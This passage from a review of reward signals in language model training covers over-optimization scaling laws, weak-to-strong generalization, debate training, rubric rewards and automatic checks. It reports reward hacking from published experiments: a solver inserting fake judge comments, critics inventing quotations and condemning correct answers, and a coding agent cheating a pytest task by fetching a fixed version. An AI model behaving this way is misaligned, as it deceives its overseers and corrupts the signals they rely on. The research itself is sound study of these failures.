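*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a version of this design to measure the gap between reward model scores and actual quality that Stiennon and colleagues had seen in 2020. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, replaced the human labelers. The researchers treated this model's score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to general requests. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized policies against the smaller models.

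They did this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, WebGPT's method of keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the policy it started as. The gold reward then followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

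Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the improvement.

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, choosing from 64 answers gives $d=1.78$ and a gain of 1.15. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000, while the smaller reward model's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it at $n=60{,}000$, where it still held. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

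They suggest that two kinds of error are at work. The first is noise. If a reward model's score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions, then an answer that scores $s$ above average is really better by only

$$s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If noise and true quality have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. This noise makes the gain smaller than the score suggests, but it cannot make quality fall. Quality can fall only if there is the second kind of error, a rule that holds for the answers in the training data but fails outside them. For example, longer answers may be better up to some length, but a reward model trained only on short ones will keep rewarding length past that point.

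Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could optimize against them for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Other results were less expected. The KL penalty from the 2020 recipe did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence and had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A larger policy started from a better position but over-optimized no more than a smaller one.

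The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of how much it helps to collect fresh labels. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.3$ and $d=10$, one stage gives a gain of 3.1 and four stages give 7.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, but it explains why later methods repeatedly collect new feedback from the judge.

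Some newer preference-training methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Over-optimization also occurs with these methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

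### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution, they prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

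$\Delta$ is the gain in true reward, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The reasoning behind the second term is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of about $2pM$ relevant answers, and the maximum of $N$ draws from a normal distribution grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$.

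The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ did not fit in any setting. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

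That is little benefit for the effort when each comparison takes an expert an hour. It also applies only to labels that are correct or have purely random errors. Systematic errors would be part of the gold reward, so neither team's design could reveal them.

### Relying on the student to outgrow its supervisor

Another hope is that a capable model can learn a task well from flawed labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The small model stood in for the human supervisor, and the large model stood in for the future system.

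The larger student model consistently did better than its weaker supervisor. This can happen because the student has already learned most of what it needs for the task during pretraining. Suppose the supervisor labels film reviews and gets 20% of them wrong at random. The student cannot predict random mistakes, so the easiest pattern for it to learn is the difference between praise and criticism, and it ends up more accurate than its labels. If the supervisor instead labels every sarcastic review as praise, a capable student can learn to make the same mistake, because the mistake follows a pattern.

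To express how far the student got, Burns and colleagues used the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{result of the method}-\text{baseline}}{\text{best attainable result}-\text{baseline}}.$$

The baseline was the weak supervisor's accuracy, and the upper limit was the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the large model scores 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels, the large model has recovered half the gap.

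GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on a set of language tasks when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Plain fine-tuning was not enough, so Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident in its own answers when they contradicted the labels. Training on the weaker model's labels worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task that matters most for preference training. There, plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between the weaker model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues concluded that preference training might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

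They also named two ways the analogy could mislead. Pretraining data contain a lot of human text, so human errors may be much easier for a future model to imitate than GPT-2's errors were for GPT-4. And people have already written about most of the test tasks, so the stronger model may have learned them in pretraining, which would not be possible for tasks beyond human ability.

Later work has tried to improve the weak supervisor. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), for instance, fine-tuned the weak model on arguments from debates between strong ones. Reinforcement learning with a weak judge, unlike imitation of its labels, rewards the student for finding the judge's mistakes.

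### Training a solver against a critic

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018, but most later experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first training run that made judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt had shown no significant gain. In both experiments, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time. Training debaters this way can improve the judge's choice between two answers, but it cannot teach a model to give better answers of its own.

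In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the debater choose its answer. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments supply the reward.) The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school contest. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged during training. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

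In the debate version, the policy plays both solver and critic under different prompts. The solver writes a solution, and the critic writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favor the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, so the critic is rewarded for getting solutions rejected. Both roles can reason at length in private before writing the text that the judge sees. For comparison, the team trained the same model without a critic, and also with rewards from the true answers.

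| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Here the baseline for the performance gap recovered is training with the judge alone:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%.$$

The percentage is less certain than it looks, because both differences are small. The figure for true answers comes from a single run. If that figure were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share would be 66%. If debate's peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its interval, the share would be 23%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

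The share of the gap recovered also depends on the baseline. With the judge's own score of 66.7% as the baseline, the method Burns and colleagues used, training without a critic recovers 56% of the gap and debate recovers 76%. The solver therefore outperformed its supervisor in this experiment even without a critic, although problems appeared later.

### What happened after the peak

Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. Kenton and colleagues rightly consider this more important than the two-point difference. They could find each peak only because they had the correct answers. A developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop and, without a critic, would keep training the solver as it got worse.

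To follow the judge's decline, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{C_a W_r-C_r W_a}{\sqrt{(C_a+C_r)(W_a+W_r)(C_a+W_a)(C_r+W_r)}},$$

where $C_a$ and $C_r$ are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $W_a$ and $W_r$ are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.69. If the solver then learns to be more persuasive, and the judge accepts 68 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, the MCC drops to 0.29 even though the average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.92. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. With one, it stayed stable for much longer.

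The solver used crude tricks, such as inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or from an opponent who had checked the work. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The solver also took mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

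These tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the team trained the solver on true answers, it did much better on the training problems than on held-out ones. When they used the judge's rewards, the gap was much smaller, probably because the same trick fools the judge on any problem, whereas solving one problem helps only a little with the next. This complicates the hope behind weak-to-strong generalization, which is that a student will generalize past its supervisor's labels to the task itself. A student can also generalize to fooling the supervisor, and in this experiment that was easier.

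Two simpler remedies made the problem worse. In the first, the team showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, as in ordinary preference training, expecting a correct solution to make a faulty one easier to spot. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. The second remedy, asking for short, numbered steps, lowered the peak and made the decline steeper. In preliminary runs, an untrained critic did no better than no critic.

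### Why the critiques had to be short

The critic can also cheat. In preliminary runs without a limit on its visible text, its critiques grew much longer and it began to win on almost every problem, because the judge found long critiques convincing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's blog post about the paper). If the judge rejects nearly every solution, a correct one earns hardly more reward than a wrong one, so the solver has little to learn from.

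The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit. All three limits worked about equally well. At 150 words, the critic sometimes came to dominate and used a lot of bold type, but the solver's accuracy held steady.

The 150-word limit is too short to explain a subtle error in a long proof, and judges most need help with that kind of error. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will fool its judge unless the designers restrict it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the game favors the critic, which can adapt to a finished solution, while the solver has to write one that will withstand any critique.

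Within the limits, the critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, but this seldom won a majority of votes. After training, the critic behaved the same whether its prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against the solver.

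Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly accept this. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts. After training, they would keep only the solver's first answer, so only the solver's accuracy would matter. But false objections may lead the judge to penalize correct solutions, so the critic's dishonesty is harmless only while the judge can recognize it.

The team also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool this judge very quickly. A critic helped, and a rebuttal by the solver helped further. With both, accuracy nearly matched what the ordinary judge had achieved with a critic alone. The transcripts were less reassuring, because the critic invented quotations from the solution and the solver replied in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues do not know why such exchanges led to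 better verdicts.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. They call this a mild test because a prompt is much easier to overcome than a tendency learned in training.

They then tested whether a critic would do better with honest incentives, using the true answers to train it. The critic learned quite well to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but only slowly to convince the judge of the right verdict. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between the flaws a model detects and those it can make clear to a reader. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial judgment.

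### A case in which the critic won

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment of very similar design. Both experiments trained a solver and a critic on mathematics under a weaker judge and compared the result with training on true answers. In the concurrent experiment, the solver's accuracy rose, and under the weaker judge it rose more with a critic than without one. But the judge got worse as training went on, whereas DeepMind's judge got better.

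The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. When it had two turns, it sometimes called the solution correct in the first and condemned it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was a copy of the debating model instead of a much smaller model.

Accuracy could still rise because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward, so the solver keeps improving as long as correct solutions receive more reward on average than wrong ones. A judge that accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones rejects most correct solutions, but it still gives them five times the average reward of wrong ones. A remaining difference in reward may be why accuracy did not collapse here as it did in DeepMind's runs without a word limit, though neither team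 measured that difference.

The experiments differed in several ways, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The concurrent experiment used Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on an older and easier set of problems. The model could solve most of them before training, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, and did not need to limit its reasoning. They also had the word limit on critiques, which seems the most likely reason for their better result, since they saw the same failure without it.

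Prover-estimator debate has also had trouble. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models under a version of this protocol, on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### When a critique improves the verdict

Training runs are expensive, so it helps to know beforehand whether a critic is likely to be useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this without training anything, by measuring how accurately a weak judge labels a stronger model's answer with and without a critic. In the condition without a critic, called consultancy, the stronger model gives its answer and then argues for it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers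 that a program can check.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly, even when most answers are correct.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
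| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

Debate can fail to help even when there is a large gap in ability between critic and judge. On the programming problems, the pair with the widest gap gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions were both met. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, which is a different skill from solving the problem, and the judge had to treat the critique as a claim to check. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judges checked much less after reading a critique and summarized the critic's opinion as if it were evidence.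 The researchers say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct answers they rejected hardly changed. For training, this is more valuable than a drop in rejected correct answers, because accepting a wrong answer trains the policy to make a mistake, while rejecting a correct one only wastes an example.

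A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their ordinary judge, although they did with the weakened one. But the two studies answer different questions. A critic that gives good advice today has not yet had thousands of training steps to learn how to fool the judge. The conditions Elasky and colleagues found are best read as requirements for starting a training run, since a critic can meet both at the start and still learn to bluff.

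It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Untrained critics failed in DeepMind's preliminary runs, which suggests that it does. But Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment that imitated training by picking the best of many sampled arguments. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic improved it little further.

### Written feedback from a scarce expert

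In these debate experiments the judge is weak but always available. For many vague tasks, by contrast, a few experts could judge the work well, but they cannot read the hundreds of thousands of outputs that reinforcement learning produces. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, let a cheap model do the routine grading and use the expert's written comments to correct it.

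In their method, the policy trains against the grader until the expert's opinion of its work stops improving. Training then pauses while the expert writes comments on a fresh sample of outputs. The researchers use these comments to update the grader, the policy resumes training against the new version, and the cycle repeats. This is the repeated feedback that Gao and colleagues analyzed, except that the expert explains each judgment instead of only choosing between two outputs.

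Ye and Benton tried it in two settings, with a stronger model as the expert. In one, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment of an AI safety project, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored them. The grader was built from the same model as the policy. They also gave one policy the expert's score on every output, around 100,000 in total, and treated its result as the best attainable. Its expert score rose by 39 points out of 100 for stories and by 18 for research plans.

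| How the comments changed the grader | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8% | 39% |
| Scoring guidelines in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert evaluations | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller amounts | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, larger amounts | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

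The baseline in this table is the untrained policy, so the percentages are not comparable with DeepMind's 45%.

Changing only the grader's prompt gave weak results. For stories, guidelines based on the expert's comments raised the recovered share from 8% to as much as 35%, but almost all of the gain came from the first revision. For research plans, a grader given such guidelines did no better than the unmodified one. Showing the grader examples of the expert's evaluations helped only for stories, and only when each story topic had its own examples. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit guidance, since the unmodified Haiku grader was already much better than the Qwen one. They also found it increasingly hard to correct a grader's judgment through its prompt once a policy had trained against that grader.

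Fine-tuning was far more effective. For research plans, it recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the expert evaluations. The written comments were essential. The team also trained a story grader on the expert's numerical scores alone, with as much data as in the largest fine-tuning run, and the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps after every update. A grader trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. Comments give the reasons for a score. Without them, a score of 62 could mean that the plot is weak or that the prose is, and the grader will probably learn some shortcut that happens to fit the scores.

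To predict how useful a grader would be, Ye and Benton measured whether it and the expert agreed on which outputs were better than average for the same prompt. If training raises the probability of each output in proportion to its advantage, meaning how far the grader's score for it exceeds that average, then a small step changes the expert's average score by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}}\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\big].$$

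$R_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's score, $A_{\text{pr}}$ is the grader's advantage and $\eta$ is the step size. If the expert's score and the grader's advantage are positively related, the step should raise the expert's score. This was a useful guide in practice, but in some later rounds the expert's score fell even though the relation was still positive. Agreement between the grader and the expert also declined during training, as the policy moved toward outputs that the grader overrated.

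The savings are large in relative terms, but the method still needs a lot of expert time. Even the smallest fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 evaluations. If a specialist took 20 minutes to read and comment on a research plan, that would come to 1,000 hours before the first update. The prompt-only methods used fewer comments, but most of their evaluations went toward detecting when over-optimization had begun and choosing the best version of the grader. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between the methods' results mean little.

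### How far a model resembles a human judge

The errors that a policy learns to exploit depend on the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, the solver most often tricked the judge by writing comments in the judge's voice. Few human graders would accept a proof because it included a comment that the judge was convinced. So the fall in accuracy without a critic may be steeper than it would be with human judges, and part of the benefit of debate may come from preventing a trick that would not have worked on them.

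Human judges have their own weaknesses, such as fatigue, haste and deference to a confident tone. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it had ordinary preference training, even without crude tricks. A simulated judge does share some human errors. For example, the preference for length that ruined DeepMind's early runs also affected the human labelers of 2020. But an experiment that uses only models cannot show which errors are shared. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and policy have similar designs and training data, unlike a person and the far more capable system that person would oversee.

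Mathematics is also a favorable subject for debate, because a critic that finds a false step can point to it and the judge can redo the calculation. There may be no such step to find when judging whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is worth pursuing, and Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder in such cases to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one. Their test may have been harder than necessary because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not on the reasoning, so a critic that exposed a faulty step had not yet shown that the answer was wrong.

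Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest extending the experiments to vague tasks by using a stronger model's judgment in place of the truth. Ye and Benton's study already does this, so its full recovery means only that Claude Opus rated the policy as highly as one trained directly on Opus's scores. If Opus overrates a certain kind of research plan, the grader that learns from it will too, and the measured quality will rise. Gao and colleagues noted a related risk in 2022, that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. A policy that exploits a small judge's errors might then exploit the same errors in the large judge used to check it.

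Brown-Cohen and Kenton also doubt that these experiments should simulate a human judge. They expect developers to train each generation of models on the judgments of the previous one, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in time. In that case the judge would be a model in practice too, and the model judge's errors in these experiments are the ones that matter. People would write the rules of the debate, audit a sample of the results and revise the rules. Auditors would need to recognize a bad result without knowing the right answer, and none of these experiments tested whether people can do that.

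## How developers combine human preferences with principles, rubrics and automatic checks

Developers' technical reports show that models already do much of the judging, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton expected. The policy still learns from a score, as it did in 2020, but the score now often comes from a program that runs tests or a model that applies written criteria. When developers still collect human comparisons, they often use them to train the model that judges.

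### Written principles

Anthropic described the original version of this approach in *Constitutional AI* in 2022. The researchers wanted to train a chatbot not to help with harmful requests without having contractors compare large numbers of harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm. In the first stage, a model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The team then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

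Preference training followed, with a model as the labeler. It read a request, two answers and a principle, and the team used the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the label. If it gives A a probability of 0.8, the loss is smallest when the reward model scores A higher than B by $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$. Labelers that reasoned in writing before they answered were almost always certain, so the team limited their probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. This caps the target score difference at about 0.41, the same as for a six-to-four split among human labelers, and keeps one overconfident label from having too much influence.

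Anthropic's final reward model learned from about 135,000 comparisons in which people judged which answer was more helpful, and about 183,000 in which a model judged which was less harmful. With AI feedback, a developer who dislikes the result can rewrite a principle instead of relabeling the data by hand. But the result depends on how the labeling model interprets the principle, and over-optimization still occurs. When Anthropic trained its policies too long, they became preachy and added stock phrases assuring users that they were valued.

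### Checks that a program can run

If a task has a known answer or a set of tests, a developer can score attempts automatically instead of using a judge. Training on these automatic checks often uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy makes several attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and become more likely, while the others get −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

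JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, used only automatic checks in the reinforcement learning of its Mellum2 model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so the team did not have to train a reward model whose noise could dominate the learning signal.

An automatic check can still be wrong. A test may accept a faulty program because it doesn't cover the case where the program fails, or reject a correct one because it requires a detail that the task never mentioned. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi, describes how its team looked for such errors. A coding agent attempted each task four times. A second agent judged the attempts against the task description and compared its verdicts with the test results. If it judged a passing program wrong, the tests were probably too lenient, and if it judged a failing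 program correct, they were probably too strict. The team also ran the tests eight times to find any whose results changed between runs.

Even a correct test does not show how the agent found its solution. In one task, Xiaomi's agent had to repair an old version of pytest, a software testing tool. It installed a newer release, in which the bug was already fixed, and read the source code. To prevent this, the team blocked network access, deleted later versions from the project's history and had another agent search for remaining leaks until it found none. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts during training, though this figure excludes any cheating the auditors missed.

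### Rubrics scored by a model

Most requests have no answer key, but people can often list what a good answer should contain. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, turned such lists into a reward in *Rubrics as Rewards* in 2025. Each request gets its own rubric, and a model decides whether the answer meets each item. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper about scoring essays, gives the reward as

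$$r=\frac{w_1c_1+w_2c_2+\cdots+w_kc_k}{w_1+w_2+\cdots+w_k}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and 0 if it does not.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. The rubric gives 5 points for warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for asking which tablets the person takes and 2 for suggesting another painkiller. An answer with only the warning scores 0.5, and so does an answer that does only the other two things, although most doctors would consider the second answer much worse. An answer that does all three but also recommends a dangerous dose scores 1, because the rubric has no item about doses.

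Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score, which worked somewhat better than adding up scores for the separate items. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, they reported relative gains of up to about 30% over training on ratings a model gave without a rubric.

Rubrics make a judge's decisions easier to inspect, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method depends heavily on how well the judge applies them. *PaperGym* (2026) adds that the judge has to run several times for every output and that the policy can exploit the judge's blind spots. The solver in DeepMind's debate experiment also exploited its judge's blind spots.

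Developers can also use human comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that reads a conversation with someone who needs emotional support and writes a weighted rubric for the next reply. In training, the model earned a higher reward when its rubric favored the reply that people had preferred. Because a rubric can favor the right reply for the wrong reasons, the researchers also rewarded the model for giving the most weight to the kind of support that the preferred reply offered most, such as comfort or advice. People never have to read the outputs of the model that later trains on the rubrics.

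### From DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made training on automatic checks popular. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it almost entirely for correct final answers. It became strong at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

DeepSeek trained the released model in four stages. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand worked solutions that human annotators helped prepare in a readable, conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning with automatic checks and a small extra reward for staying in one language. Next, DeepSeek used the model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned on the combined set. The last stage was reinforcement learning on both reasoning and other tasks, with automatic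 checks for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Only this last stage resembled the preference training of 2020, but with comparisons made by a model instead of people. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, chose the better answer in the 66,000 pairs that trained the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because the policy began to exploit them in longer runs.

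Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, gave human preferences a larger role in Kimi K2, released in July 2025. It first fine-tuned the model on public and in-house preference data to judge answers. During reinforcement learning on open-ended requests, K2 wrote several answers and acted as its own critic, comparing them in pairs. The critic used general rubrics about clarity, conversation and objectivity, rules against known tricks such as opening with praise for the user, and rubrics that human annotators had written for particular kinds of request. Moonshot warned that these rubrics could favor confident answers even when a question was ambiguous.

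According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that only produce a number. For tasks that are hard to verify, it writes rubrics and has the model being trained evaluate the outputs, reasoning in writing before it gives a score. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge as well as to answer. This still requires human annotations, but only "a minimal set".

The report credits the method with robust scoring and better performance but gives no figures in its description of the judge. The method also risks missing errors, because a model that has learned a false claim may both write it and approve it. Training on human annotations can correct this only for the kinds of error that the annotations include.

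Developers want fewer human judgments because training produces so much material. Each training step for MiMo-V2.6 produced about 25,000 attempts, averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. At ten minutes per attempt, people would need more than 4,000 hours to judge the attempts from one step. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model, of which about $330,000 (12.7%) went to model graders. The MiMo-V2.6 report's account of this training mentions no reward model built from human comparisons.

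### What closed developers disclose

Companies that keep their models' weights private usually publish a system card with each major release, which describes safety tests at length but training only in general terms. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, for example, listed human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 stated that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and that the training data include material from users and human trainers.

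Neither card reports how many human comparisons there were, who made them, or how the company weighs them against automatic checks. Lambert writes in his textbook chapter *Preference Data* that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Readers can therefore learn from a system card that a developer uses human feedback, but not how much it affects the model's behavior.

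### Adding scores or setting conditions

Once a developer has more than one signal for the same output, it has to combine them. The obvious method is a weighted sum,

$$R=C+wP,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the output passes the automatic check and 0 if it fails, $P$ is a preference score and $w$ is its weight. Suppose output A passes the tests but is badly written and gets a preference score of 0.2. Output B fails the tests but looks excellent and gets 0.9.

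| How the scores combine | Output A | Output B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with $w=1$ | 1.2 | 0.9 | A |
| Sum with $w=2$ | 1.4 | 1.8 | B |
| Product, $C\times P$ | 0.2 | 0 | A |

The ranking changes at $w=1/(0.9-0.2)\approx 1.43$. If preference scores lie between 0 and 1, any weight below 1 keeps every passing output ahead of every failing one. But a reward model like the one from 2020 has no upper limit on its scores. If a policy learns to raise its preference score to 3, that score can outweigh a failed test even at a weight of 0.5.

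Multiplying the preference score by the result of a pass/fail check gives a failing output zero reward, however attractive it looks. This makes errors in the check more harmful, because a high preference score can't make up for a test that wrongly rejects a good program. If every attempt at a task fails, all rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that task.

Xiaomi used a gate for programming tasks that its model already passed often. An agent compared several attempts at each task and wrote two rubrics, one for the quality of the program and one for how the agent had worked, such as whether it had checked its changes. The reward was

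$$R=T\times Q\times B,$$

where $T$ is 1 if the attempt passes the tests and 0 if it fails, $Q$ is its score for the quality of the program and $B$ is its score for how the agent worked. A passing program that scores 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72, and another that scores 0.6 and 0.5 earns 0.30. The policy can therefore still learn from a task after all its attempts pass.

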